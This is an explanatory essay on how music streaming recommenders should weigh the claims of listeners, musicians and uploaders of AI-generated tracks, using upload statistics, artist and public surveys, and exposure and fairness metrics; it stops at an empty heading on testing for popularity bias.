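# Whose interests a music recommender should serve when generated tracks are unlimited

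## How streaming recommenders work and what generated music changes

A music recommender is the software that a streaming service such as Spotify, Apple Music or Deezer uses to choose and order the tracks it offers a listener. It fills the home page and personal playlists, and it picks what plays after an album ends. Listeners can also search for a song by name, but nobody can look through a hundred million tracks, so a song that appears in no playlist or recommendation depends on people who already know it exists. Whoever sets the recommender's objective, the quantity it is built to maximize, therefore has a large say in which musicians find an audience.

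Since 2025 at the latest, generated tracks have made up a growing share of the music delivered to streaming services. These are recordings that an AI system made wholly or almost wholly, often from a line or two of text. In AI-assisted tracks, a person used AI for part of the work. The line between the two is a matter of convention. Under a voluntary labelling scheme that the recording industry's trade bodies announced in July 2026, an assisted recording is one that humans substantially created, with people performing the lead vocals and primary instruments (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

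### From catalogue to playlist

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) groups recommenders with search engines because both help people find what they need in a repository of items. A search engine works from a typed query. When a listener opens a music app without typing one, the service has to infer from her past behaviour what she would like to hear.

A recommender first narrows the catalogue to a few hundred or thousand candidate tracks, because scoring every track for every listener would take too much computation. It uses quick methods to find these candidates, such as picking songs played by people with similar listening histories or new releases by artists the listener follows. A track that isn't selected at this stage cannot appear in the listener's recommendations, however well it would have suited them. This is also the simplest stage at which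 to exclude a whole class of tracks, as Deezer does with the generated tracks it detects.

Next, a statistical model estimates a match value for each candidate track, which is the chance that the track will satisfy the listener. Engineers can't observe satisfaction directly, so they train the model on behavior they can observe, such as whether people finished, skipped or saved a track. A match value of 0.7 means the model predicts that seven out of ten such recommendations will satisfy the listener.

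The recommender then orders the candidates, most simply by match value, highest first. Services adjust the result, for instance to stop one artist from taking five places in a row. A company that wants to help lesser-known musicians can add a bonus or quota for them at this stage.

The listener's plays and skips become training data for the next round of recommendations. The service collects evidence mainly about tracks it offered, which is a known weakness of this loop. A song that nobody saw has no plays, so the model has little basis for rating it highly and the song remains unseen, while songs with an early lead gather more evidence and more listeners. Ekstrand and colleagues mention research on these rich-get-richer effects alongside work on popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular artists more than listeners' own tastes would warrant. Fake plays also become training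 data unless the service filters them out.

### Listeners on one side, creators on the other

A streaming service is a two-sided market, a business that brings together two groups, each of which comes because the other is there. Listeners subscribe for the catalogue, and creators deliver their music to reach those listeners. "Creator" here means everyone who supplies tracks and gains when people hear them, though research papers often say "provider". The recommender gives creators exposure, which is the listener attention it directs to them, weighted by position in the list because many people hear the first track and few reach the thirtieth. Exposure brings money as well as fame, since services commonly pay rights holders in proportion to plays.

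Listeners, creators and the company that runs the service could each be a principal, a party whose interests the recommender is there to serve. Their interests overlap a good deal, because when a listener discovers a band she loves, she, the band and the company all benefit. Their interests diverge when the service must choose between a safe track by a famous artist and a slightly riskier one by an unknown artist.

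Sorting by match value takes a position in this conflict, though it looks neutral. Ekstrand and colleagues connect many systems of this kind with a principle called fitness, which holds that goods should go to those best able to use or enjoy them. Applied to music, this principle gives creators exposure only to the extent that their tracks suit listeners, and no further claim to it. This is a respectable view of what creators are owed, but it needs a defence like any other.

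### The problem in symbols

Let a policy $\pi$ give each listener $u$ a distribution over tracks, where $\pi_u(i)$ is the share of her listening that goes to track $i$. The shares add up to 1. (If the service shows ranked lists, a track's share comes from the chance of its appearing at each position, multiplied by the attention that the position attracts.) Write $v_{ui}$ for the match value of track $i$ for listener $u$, $h_u$ for the hours she spends with recommendations, and $T_c$ for the set of tracks by creator $c$. The policy then fixes a satisfaction for each listener and an exposure for each creator:

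$$S_u(\pi)=\sum_i \pi_u(i)\,v_{ui}, \qquad E_c(\pi)=\sum_u h_u\sum_{i\in T_c}\pi_u(i).$$

With $n$ listeners and $m$ creators, the designer's problem is to choose

$$\max_\pi\; F\big(S_1,\dots,S_n;\;E_1,\dots,E_m\big),$$

and the whole dispute is over $F$.

Suppose Ana and Ben each listen for one hour, and the catalogue holds one song by an established band and one by a newcomer. The band's song has a match value of 0.9 for both listeners, while the newcomer's has 0.8 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. If $F$ is the sum of their satisfactions, the band gets both hours and the newcomer gets none, although Ana would have liked the newcomer's song almost as much. If the service instead gives the newcomer half of Ana's hour, her satisfaction falls to 0.85, average satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.875, and the newcomer gets half an hour of exposure. Listening data can provide the match values but can't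 settle whether this exchange is good, so the designer has to choose $F$.

The choice of $F$ also affects whether the service can solve the problem one listener at a time. It can when only the sum of satisfactions counts, because Ana's recommendations don't affect Ben's satisfaction. But if each creator must get a minimum amount of exposure, how much of the newcomer's music Ana should hear depends on how much of it Ben hears.

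The formula leaves out a lot. It has no term for boredom, so taken literally it would play each listener's best track forever. It also treats estimated match values as true values. But it is good enough for stating who gains and who loses under a given rule.

### How many generated tracks arrive

Deezer, a Paris company, has a catalogue of about 120 million songs (Paste Magazine, *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, 2026). When it introduced a detector in January 2025, it found about 10,000 generated tracks a day (Music Business Worldwide, *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*). The daily count had passed 30,000 by September (Deezer, *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025) and 50,000 by November (Deezer, 2025). *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* (Music In Africa) reports a sharp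 rise in January 2026. By April, generated tracks made up 44% of new songs (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*), and in July Deezer announced that the share had passed half (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

| Month | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
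| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music In Africa |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | The Star |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | Deezer |

The calculated column is rough because Deezer rounds its numbers, but it suggests that the rate of uploads the detector does not flag has barely changed. Musicians seem to upload about as much as before, and nearly all the growth in supply is generated music.

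"Half of uploads" describes the busiest days, so the share on ordinary days is presumably a little lower. The reported count has not risen since June. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in October in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, still gave nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day, as did Knauth (2026) in *Kampf gegen KI-Songflut* on 3 December. Uploads may have levelled off, or the company may be repeating an old number. Its running totals are slight evidence for the second explanation. Deezer counted 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day, which is well above any daily figure it has published. Scans of music already in the catalogue could account for the gap.

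All of these figures come from Deezer's own detector, which it also licenses to others, so it has some commercial interest in the problem looking large. Deezer states that the detector misses about 2 generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human-made track in 10,000. Those rates can hold only for generators whose output the detector recognises. Bob Sturm, who researches AI and music at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, told Knauth that the telltale signatures change with new versions of the generators, so detectors need constant retraining. The count excludes AI-assisted tracks. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says these remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

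Apple Music provides a partial check on Deezer's figures because it uses its own detection models, as Apple's *Measuring Impact* explains. In April 2026, its vice president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the music the service receives is "100% AI", according to TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’*. Deezer's figure for the same month was 44%. The two companies define and detect generated music separately, so agreement to within about ten percentage points is decent evidence of the approximate share of new music that is generated.

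Spotify's numbers are bigger and harder to use. Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen*, reports that the company removed over 50 million spam and low-quality AI tracks from its recommendations in 2026 and deleted more than 75 million tracks altogether. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, gives the period for the 50 million as the past year instead. Knauth points out that Spotify did not explain what it means by spam. Some of those tracks may be duplicates or clipped recordings not made by AI, and we can't calculate what share of uploads the counts represent without the total number of uploads.

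### How much of it people hear

Generated tracks account for 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, a range the company gave in April 2026 and repeated in July and October. Deezer also judged up to 85% of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that somebody arranged the plays to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to generated music makes up between 0.15 and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Schusser's figure for Apple Music is below 0.5% of usage. However, 9to5Mac reports that Apple puts manipulated streams at under 0.5% of all streams on its service, far below Deezer's 8%, and the gap may be due as much to how each company looks for fraud as to how much fraud there is.

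Some evidence suggests that people do not want generated music. *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate, which found that interest in AI music had fallen and that listening showed no sustained rise to match the uploads. Spotify says that tracks it believes to be generated are ten times as likely to stay below the 1,000 plays that a track needs before it earns royalties. Deezer, however, attributes its low share of listening to generated tracks to keeping detected tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. In the symbols above, the company has set $\pi_u(i)$ to zero for those tracks, and the 1 to 3% comes from listeners who reach them by other routes. The share is therefore weak evidence of what listeners would accept from a recommender that treated generated tracks like any others. In a blind test that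 Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of participants could not tell two generated songs from a human-made one.

The more recent *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one generated track in their playlists, whereas 74% of the streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none. Generated tracks could still make up less than half a percent of the newcomers' playlists. If each newcomer brought 200 tracks and the generated ones were distributed at random, a share of about 0.4% would be enough for 57% of people to have at least one. The playlist figures are therefore consistent with a very small amount of listening spread over many people, most of whom probably do not know about it.

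### Tracks multiply, hours do not

Adding up exposure over all creators gives

$$\sum_c E_c(\pi)=\sum_u h_u,$$

the total hours that listeners spend with recommendations. The number of tracks does not appear on the right-hand side. If a thousand new accounts each add one generated track to Ana and Ben's catalogue, there are still two hours to hand out, and an equal split would leave every creator about seven seconds. Sorting by match value would give the new accounts nothing at all, unless one of their tracks scored above 0.9 for Ana or Ben.

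Listening time can grow somewhat as services sign up subscribers or people leave the music on for longer, but it cannot keep pace with the supply of generated tracks, which rose ninefold in seventeen months. At three minutes a track, one day's generated uploads to Deezer would take one person about half a year of nonstop listening to hear. Any exposure the recommender gives these tracks therefore comes almost entirely from listening time that other creators would have had. The resulting fall in each creator's exposure or income is known as dilution.

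## Who has a claim on the recommender

Creators compete for these fixed hours, but listeners do not compete with one another because, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out, better recommendations for one listener take nothing away from another. A designer can therefore try to please every listener but has to choose among creators, which requires knowing whose interests belong in $F$, and why.

### The parties

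| Party | What it wants from the recommender | Ground of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | Music they enjoy, some of it new to them | They pay, in money or by hearing advertisements |
| Recording artists | An audience, income, recognition | Listeners come for their recordings |
| Songwriters | Royalties and credit | They wrote the song, though someone else may have recorded it |
| Labels | A return on the recordings they financed | Investment and contracts |
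| The service | Revenue, and subscribers who stay | It built the system and bears the costs |
| Uploaders of generated tracks | An audience, income, sometimes a hearing for their own words | Disputed |
| Artists whose recordings trained the generators | Credit, payment, protection against displacement | Their work went into tracks that now compete with theirs |

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list for a hypothetical music service and adds concert venues, whose ticket sales depend partly on which artists people discover. In its scheme the label is the provider, while artists and songwriters are "upstream", where recommendations reach them through the label. A recommender can seldom treat labels, artists and songwriters differently, since one play benefits all of them and their contracts divide the money. But their interests sometimes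 differ. If three bands have recorded the same song, the songwriter earns from whichever version plays, while each band earns only when its own version plays. A large label may earn as much from one star as from forty moderately popular acts, but those acts lose income if the recommender favours the star.

Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, set out the parties' wishes for a French streaming service devoted to independent music. Artists should have the same chance of being recommended whatever their popularity, and listeners should get recommendations that fit their tastes. Muhlenbach proposed suggesting music moderately unlike what the listener already plays, favouring neglected artists, and telling the listener that the suggestions are bold. This reduces the conflict between listeners and artists when a neglected artist suits the listener about as well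 as a famous one. It does not reduce the conflict among artists, who still compete for the same listening hours.

Wanting exposure is also different from having a claim to it. The philosopher John Broome uses "claim" for a duty owed to a particular person, and holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) develops this theory with two examples. In one, a man owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair between the two, but both still have a complaint because he owed them the full amounts. In the other, two partners divide the 20 that their joint project is worth, after one worked on it one day a week and the other three. The one-day partner fairly gets 5 and can't complain about not getting the other 15, because she only had a claim to a share.

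Creators' claims to exposure nearly all resemble the partners'. Unless a contract says so, a service doesn't owe any band four hundred hours regardless of who else is making music. If creator $c$ has a claim of strength $s_c$ and there are $H$ hours to share, the proportional share is

$$E_c=H\,\frac{s_c}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

Each new claimant reduces everyone else's fair share. Dividing Ana and Ben's two hours of listening equally among two bands and a thousand uploaders gives each about seven seconds. That is fair if they all have equal claims, but grossly unfair to the bands if the uploaders have none.

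Researchers often don't address this question. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, found that papers often don't sufficiently discuss their underlying ethical claims. *FaiRIR* (2022), which presents algorithms for "related item" recommendations, considers equal exposure and exposure by merit, endorses neither, and leaves the desired distribution as a setting. That is reasonable for a paper about algorithms, but someone at the streaming service still has to choose the setting.

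### Two reasons to count creators

One reason for a service to care about creators is that listeners lose if creators leave. *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation* (2020) appeals to this reason when it concludes that platforms such as Spotify must study how their algorithms affect artists if they want to sustain their business. The other reason is that creators matter in themselves, either because their welfare counts like anyone else's or because the service owes them fair treatment. Ekstrand and colleagues similarly distinguish diversity, which serves listeners, from provider fairness, which is a matter of justice, though the same change to a playlist can promote both.

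In symbols, the instrumental view and the view that creators' welfare matters in itself are

$$F_{\text{instrumental}}=\sum_u\big(S_u^{\text{now}}+S_u^{\text{later}}\big),\qquad F_{\text{welfare}}=F_{\text{instrumental}}+\lambda\sum_c w(E_c).$$

Listeners' later satisfaction depends on which creators are still supplying music. The function $w(E_c)$ measures how much creator $c$ benefits from her exposure, $E_c$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much listener satisfaction the service will give up for a gain to creators. A duty of fair treatment differs from either formula because it concerns how creators' exposures compare with one another.

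Suppose Vera and two hundred other folk guitarists sound much alike, and all have a match value of 0.8 for Ana. The recommender breaks the tie by past plays, so Vera gets no plays. No listener would notice if she gave up and deleted her tracks, so on the instrumental view the service has no reason to recommend her. If her welfare counts, the service should give her a turn, because Ana loses nothing and a musician's first hour of exposure probably does her more good than the hundredth hour. Fairness also supports giving Vera a turn, since her music suits Ana exactly as well as the music Ana gets. If Vera's match value were 0.78, Ana would lose a little, and whether to give Vera a turn would depend on $\lambda$.

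The views also differ over the most famous artists. Suppose a star threatens to withdraw her catalogue unless the service promotes her new album above songs that listeners would like better. On the instrumental view, the service should give in if losing her catalogue would hurt listeners more than promoting the album would. Concern for creators gives the service no further reason to agree, because extra plays do her little good and come at the expense of other artists. The instrumental view therefore gives creators priority according to how much they could hurt listeners by leaving. Estimating how many would leave requires models of creator behaviour.

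Generated music weakens the instrumental reason. The more easily a generator can imitate any artist, the more artists are in Vera's position. This is plausible on sound alone, since nearly everyone in a blind test commissioned by Deezer failed to tell generated songs from a human-made one. But *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found that listeners' attitudes towards AI also influence how much they like a piece. If it matters to listeners that a person made the music, human musicians will be harder to replace than the blind test implies. Even so, anyone who cares about musicians only for the listeners' sake should expect to care less as generators improve.

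### The case for serving listeners alone

Listeners pay for the service, which presents songs to them under headings such as "Recommended for you". If it quietly picks a worse song to help somebody else, it misleads them. Listeners can also leave, and a service without listeners is of no use to artists. Several of the Dutch musicians interviewed for *Amplifying Artists' Voices* (Dinnissen and Bauer, 2023) made this point.

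The best argument, I think, would be that there are cheaper ways to help artists.

The earlier policy moved half of Ana's hour from the established band to the newcomer and lowered her satisfaction from 0.9 to 0.85. Suppose, for illustration, that the hour is worth 40 cents to her and that half an hour of plays earns a creator 4 cents. Ana then loses about 2 cents' worth of enjoyment, the newcomer gains 4 cents and the band loses 4. The service could have transferred the 4 cents from the band to the newcomer directly, without changing Ana's playlist.

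Another worry is accountability, because a company that says it balances many interests can defend almost any playlist, including one full of music it gets cheaply. Burke and colleagues found that Spotify says, at the bottom of one of its pages, that it puts listener satisfaction first but that the cost of content may influence recommendations. If the recommender were meant to serve only listeners, that influence would clearly be a fault.

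Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Paying customers don't cancel a business's duties to its suppliers. The freedom to leave also supports musicians' claims, since a listener can switch services in an afternoon, while a musician who leaves a large service loses the audience there. Exposure brings a newcomer followers, concert bookings and the listening data the recommender needs to stop underrating them, none of which a 4-cent transfer can provide. The accountability worry is more serious, but a service could address it by publishing its trade-off weight.

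Listeners may also care about creators. In the interviews for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), very few users had thought about fairness to providers, but after a short discussion many called it important. This is modest evidence, because people rarely tell an interviewer that fairness doesn't matter to them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* that the way platforms distribute attention needs its own principles of justice, beyond freedom of expression. He is writing about public communication, and it is debatable how much of his argument applies to songs. One of Dinnissen and Bauer's musicians doubted that a platform has to be completely fair, because record shop staff always had particular tastes and limited knowledge. But an artist whom one shop ignored could try another, whereas there are only a few large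 streaming services.

The case for serving only listeners is strong against policies that make recommendations noticeably worse. It is very weak when two tracks suit the listener about equally, as with Vera, because nobody will cancel a subscription over a difference they can't notice. So it supports a small trade-off weight better than a weight of zero.

### Whether an uploader of generated tracks has the same claim

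The claimant here is the person or company behind the upload. Whether that claim equals a musician's depends on what gives musicians theirs.

Effort is a poor measure of what a creator deserves from the recommender. Some great songs took ten minutes to write, and years of practice don't oblige anyone to listen. If claims did depend on effort, a musician who spent 100 hours on one song would have the same claim as an uploader who spent six minutes on each of 1,000 generated tracks, and each track would have a thousandth of the song's claim. The partners in Wintein and Heilmann's example earned their shares by working on something of value. If a track adds nothing to what listeners already have, the work behind it gives its creator little claim.

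Livelihood separates musicians from uploaders of generated tracks less well. Some uploaders may live on their tracks, while many musicians have other jobs and would lose little income if their streams vanished. A rule based on livelihood would favour people who already earn money from music, whatever tools they use. It would give nothing to people who earn money from fake plays, which made up most of the streams of generated tracks that Deezer examined.

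Some uploaders have a good claim because they use their tracks to express something. Michigan Public describes Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses the song generator Suno to turn her words into R&B songs under the name Xania Monet. The songs have reached the Billboard charts. Because an AI system sings them, they would presumably count as generated under the industry's labelling scheme, yet Jones has as much to say as many singers. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) also note in *Who Gets Heard?* that generators let people without musical training compose. An account that produces thousands of sleep tracks has no comparable claim, and neither does a session musician who records background music to order. Sorting works by expression therefore gives different groups from sorting them by whether they were generated.

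Every uploader also meets the last ground, being a person. If everyone deserves equal consideration, an uploader deserves as much as a guitarist, including an explanation when the service removes a track by mistake. But this gives each person one claim, however many tracks or accounts he has. An uploader can therefore have the same kind of claim as a musician, and occasionally one as strong, but none of the four grounds makes it stronger simply because he has more tracks.

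The artists whose recordings trained the generators have a complaint primarily against the companies that used their work. The complaint extends to the recommender because giving exposure to generated tracks leaves less for theirs. Michigan Public reports that in February 2026 artists' groups published an open letter, "Say No To Suno", objecting that generated tracks dilute the royalties of the musicians whose work they derive from. Some labels and publishers have struck licensing deals with generator companies, under which artists who opt in would be paid. For everyone else, it is hard to work out who is owed what because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, closed training data make it impossible to trace where generated music comes from. Wintein and Heilmann's theory allows a group to have a claim even when its members' individual shares are uncertain. Musicians could thus have a joint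 claim to protection from displacement, though this would not settle which of them a recommender should promote.

### What artists say

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed nine artists from the Spanish-speaking music market between December 2019 and March 2020 for *What is fair?* (2021). Dinnissen and Bauer adapted the same questions for 14 interviews with 17 Dutch artists in early 2022.

| Question | Ferraro and colleagues (9 artists) | Dinnissen and Bauer (14 interviews) |
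|---|---|---|
| Recommend more music by less popular artists? | All in favour | Generally in favour |
| Intervene for gender balance? | All in favour | 7 for, 5 against, 2 undecided |
| Promote local music? | All in favour, but only 3 clearly for quotas | 6 for, 4 against, 4 undecided |
| Steer listeners' taste? | Against, as regards musical style | All for encouraging listeners to explore |
| Recommend artists more if they have more music? | 3 for, 4 against, 2 undecided | Not reported |

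The last question, whether more tracks should earn an artist more exposure, comes closest to the problem of unlimited supply, and musicians disagreed about it even before generated music arrived in bulk. One artist in favour said that you are bound to come across somebody who has made 25 records, just as you are outside streaming. Another argued that more songs can satisfy more kinds of listener. One opponent said they knew many amazing bands with only one album, and another thought a large catalogue should count only if the albums differ.

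The Dutch artists considered more than their own interests. Some said that not all music is worth recommending, and one proposed giving listeners 80% what they already choose and 20% something else. In ten of the interviews, artists wanted the service to distinguish between types of listener, for example by offering more discoveries to young people.

Both samples are small, and the second consists of volunteers. Bauer worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Neither sample included musicians who had already given up, who may have had the strongest complaints. *Fairness and Transparency in Music Recommender Systems* (Dinnissen, 2024) reports that artists want services to be more open about their recommendations, as did most artists in the earlier studies. None of this work covers how exposure should be divided between musicians and uploaders of generated tracks.

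### What the public says

For a Deezer survey that Wendel reported in November 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries about generated music. Of these, 69% believed that it threatens artists' livelihoods, and 80% wanted labels on both generated and AI-assisted tracks. Among the 6,672 who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service recommends a generated track, but only 41% wanted to filter such tracks out, and 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Views also varied with how AI is used, as 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with AI and little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

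Deezer has a stake in these answers because its detector makes possible the labels that people say they want. Deezer applied for two patents on the detector in December 2024, and Billboard uses it to check chart songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. Ipsos ran the survey, which is some reassurance about the counting but less about the choice of questions.

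Luminate's survey also found discomfort with AI music. Michigan Public reports that net interest, which is negative when more people feel uncomfortable than comfortable with AI music, fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. About a third of respondents were indifferent. The questions covered partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics, as well as fully generated songs, so the figures don't measure opposition to generated tracks alone.

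Surveys like these are good evidence of whether listeners want to be told when a track is generated, because the question is about their own wishes. They are worse evidence of what people will play, since most of Deezer's newcomers turned out to have generated tracks in their playlists. They also don't establish that generated music threatens livelihoods, though 69% believe it does, or that uploaders have no claim. Opinion also changes quickly and varies by country. The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%, while in Brazil it is 61%.

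The most serious gap for setting a trade-off weight is that none of the published questions includes what listeners would have to give up. Someone who worries about musicians' livelihoods may or may not accept a less suitable song one time in twenty to support them. To find out, a service would have to offer listeners that exchange and measure what listeners and musicians each gain and lose.

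## Measuring listener satisfaction, artist exposure and popularity bias

Weighing what listeners lose against what musicians gain takes a number for listener satisfaction, and the cheapest one is how much of a song people play. *MusicRec* (2026) uses the completion ratio

$$c_i=\min\left(1,\frac{d_i}{D_i}\right),$$

where $D_i$ is the length of track $i$ and $d_i$ is the time the listener spent on it. The data come from Last.fm, a website that logs what its members play, and they don't include playing time. The ratio therefore uses the gap before the next song in the session. If Ana pauses a song after a minute to answer the phone, it counts as finished. The last song of a session gets no ratio at all, although it may be the one that made her close the app.

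Streaming services can log playing time exactly, but people tend to finish songs they already know. Suppose Ana plays 95 of 100 familiar songs to the end and only 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A recommender that maximizes completion will never offer her an unfamiliar song, even if five of those 60 would have become favourites. In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe this problem from their work on YouTube Music. They argue that a recommender that only predicts replays eventually fails even at that, because listeners stop finding new music and their engagement levels off or declines. A partial remedy is to compare unfamiliar songs only with each other.

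Skips are ambiguous evidence of dissatisfaction, though they look clearer because the listener has to act. *MeloTune* (2026) defines the skip rate as the share of queued tracks that listeners skip before some fraction of the track has played, so the rate depends heavily on the fraction chosen. A listener may skip a song after five seconds because she dislikes it or because she heard it that morning. People exploring new music skip often and may enjoy doing so. Music can also easily get a low skip rate when nobody is paying attention to it. Sleep tracks, for example, should have very low skip rates because much of their audience is asleep.

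A return visit is better evidence because the listener chooses the music again. In *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (2026), researchers used Spotify data to measure the share of people who returned to an audiobook within 14 days. They warn that this penalizes short recordings, which people can finish in one sitting. Returning to a song nearly always means replaying it, so the measure may suit music better than books. But a service should count only the returns that listeners make themselves, for instance by searching for the song, because repeat plays started by the recommender mostly reflect its own choices.

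Subscriptions matter most to the company, but cancellations are a slow and noisy signal. Suppose 2% of subscribers cancel each month, and a service tests a new playlist on 10,000 subscribers while another 10,000 keep the old one. About 200 people would cancel in each group, and the two counts would typically differ by about 20 by chance, so it would be hard to notice if the new playlist increased cancellations by a tenth. People also cancel because of the price, or stay because they forgot to cancel. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster substitute, counting listeners as lost after 30 days without an interaction, though some of them may only be on a long holiday.

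The alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-question survey placed under videos. It argues that behaviour alone can't determine the absolute level of satisfaction. But very few viewers answer the survey, so surveys are probably most useful for checking the other measures. A service could ask a few thousand listeners about particular tracks and see which behaviour predicts their answers, separately for familiar and unfamiliar music.

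What a match value means also depends on the measure chosen. A model trained on completed plays predicts only whether the listener will finish a song, and she may finish it without being glad she heard it.

### Exposure in a five-track list

Exposure is easier to measure, since the service knows what it showed to whom. Researchers usually estimate it from the frequency and rank of recommendations, as *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) notes. Let $w_k$ be the attention that position $k$ attracts, and let $c_u(k)$ be the creator of the track at position $k$ in listener $u$'s list. With $K$ positions and $h_u$ hours of listening, creator $c$ gets

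$$E_c=\sum_u h_u\,\frac{\sum_{k:\,c_u(k)=c}w_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k}.$$

A common choice of weight is $w_k=1/\log_2(k+1)$, which falls quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose Ana spends an hour with a list of five tracks:

| Position | Creator | Weight | Share of attention | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Established band | 1.00 | 33.9% | 20.3 |
| 2 | Newcomer | 0.63 | 21.4% | 12.8 |
| 3 | Established band | 0.50 | 17.0% | 10.2 |
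| 4 | Vera | 0.43 | 14.6% | 8.8 |
| 5 | Uploader of generated tracks | 0.39 | 13.1% | 7.9 |

The band has two places and gets 30.5 minutes, while Vera gets less than nine. These numbers depend heavily on the weights. If half the remaining audience left after each track, the weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and Vera would get less than four minutes from the same list.

A service should therefore estimate the weights from its own listeners. Raw play counts are a poor guide, because earlier versions of the recommender put the best-matched tracks at the top, and listeners would have played those tracks often in any position. Ranganathan and colleagues mention this problem as a known weakness of methods that correct for position. Shuffling the list for a small random group of listeners would separate the effect of position from that of match quality, though that group would get somewhat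 worse recommendations.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

To see how unequally a service distributes exposure, line up the creators from least to most exposed and plot the share of all exposure that they have received up to each point. This is the Lorenz curve. In Ana's list, the least exposed creator has 13%, the bottom two have 28%, the bottom three have 49% and all four have 100%. Under perfect equality the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, or equivalently

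$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|E_i-E_j|}{2m^2\bar E},$$

where $m$ is the number of creators and $\bar E$ is their average exposure. It is 0 when everyone has the same exposure and close to 1 when one creator out of many has all of it. For Ana's list it is 0.30.

The coefficient depends on which artists are counted. Adding four artists whom the recommender never shows raises it from 0.30 to 0.65, and adding a thousand raises it above 0.99, even though the original four artists' exposure is unchanged. A service could make exposure look more equal by leaving out artists who get none, so it should report the coefficient both with and without them.

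A low Gini coefficient doesn't mean the recommendations are good either. Choosing tracks at random would bring it close to 0 over enough listeners, but most of those listeners would dislike the result. The coefficient also doesn't depend on which artists are on top, so swapping Vera with the band would leave it unchanged.

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026) uses a curve to show where exposure goes, which a single coefficient would not show. It sorts the catalogue from most to least popular and plots the share of recommendations that the items receive. A lower curve means that the hits get less exposure. On the music dataset Yambda-50M, the proposed training method had a lower curve than its competitors over most of the range, and the extra exposure went to items of middling and low popularity.

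Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, points out that researchers often use fairness measures without knowing which recommendations would produce the best or worst score. A service with fewer places in its lists than tracks in its catalogue can't give every track equal exposure, so it can't achieve a track-level Gini coefficient of 0. A value of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest value the service could achieve.

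### From exposure to streams, income and careers

Showing people a song doesn't make them play it. Ranganathan and colleagues tested six changes to the YouTube Music homepage, each for two weeks on millions of daily visitors. One change raised the scores of recent releases, which made them appear on screen far more often in the first days, but engagement with them did not rise measurably over the two weeks. Because users weren't clicking these recommendations, other parts of the system reduced them to their normal number within days, so measuring exposure only on the first day would have made the change look successful.

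Streams can also grow without the audience growing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated listeners and recommenders using Last.fm data. The top-ranked tracks gained plays but almost no new listeners, because the same people played them more. A band with a thousand plays from ten fans may earn as much as one with a thousand plays from 800 people, but it is much less likely to fill a concert hall. Counting distinct listeners as well as plays would show this difference.

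Income is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because it depends on contracts and payment thresholds. Suppose a service divides 180,000 plays equally among 200 folk guitarists with one track each, so that every track gets 900 plays. On Spotify, where a track needs 1,000 plays to earn royalties, the guitarists would earn nothing even though their exposure was perfectly equal.

Evidence about an artist's career prospects would include followers gained, concert bookings, and whether people keep playing her music after the recommender stops promoting it. The studies of popularity bias below measure only plays or recommendations, so they can't show how much the bias harms a musician's career.

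### Testing for popularity bias

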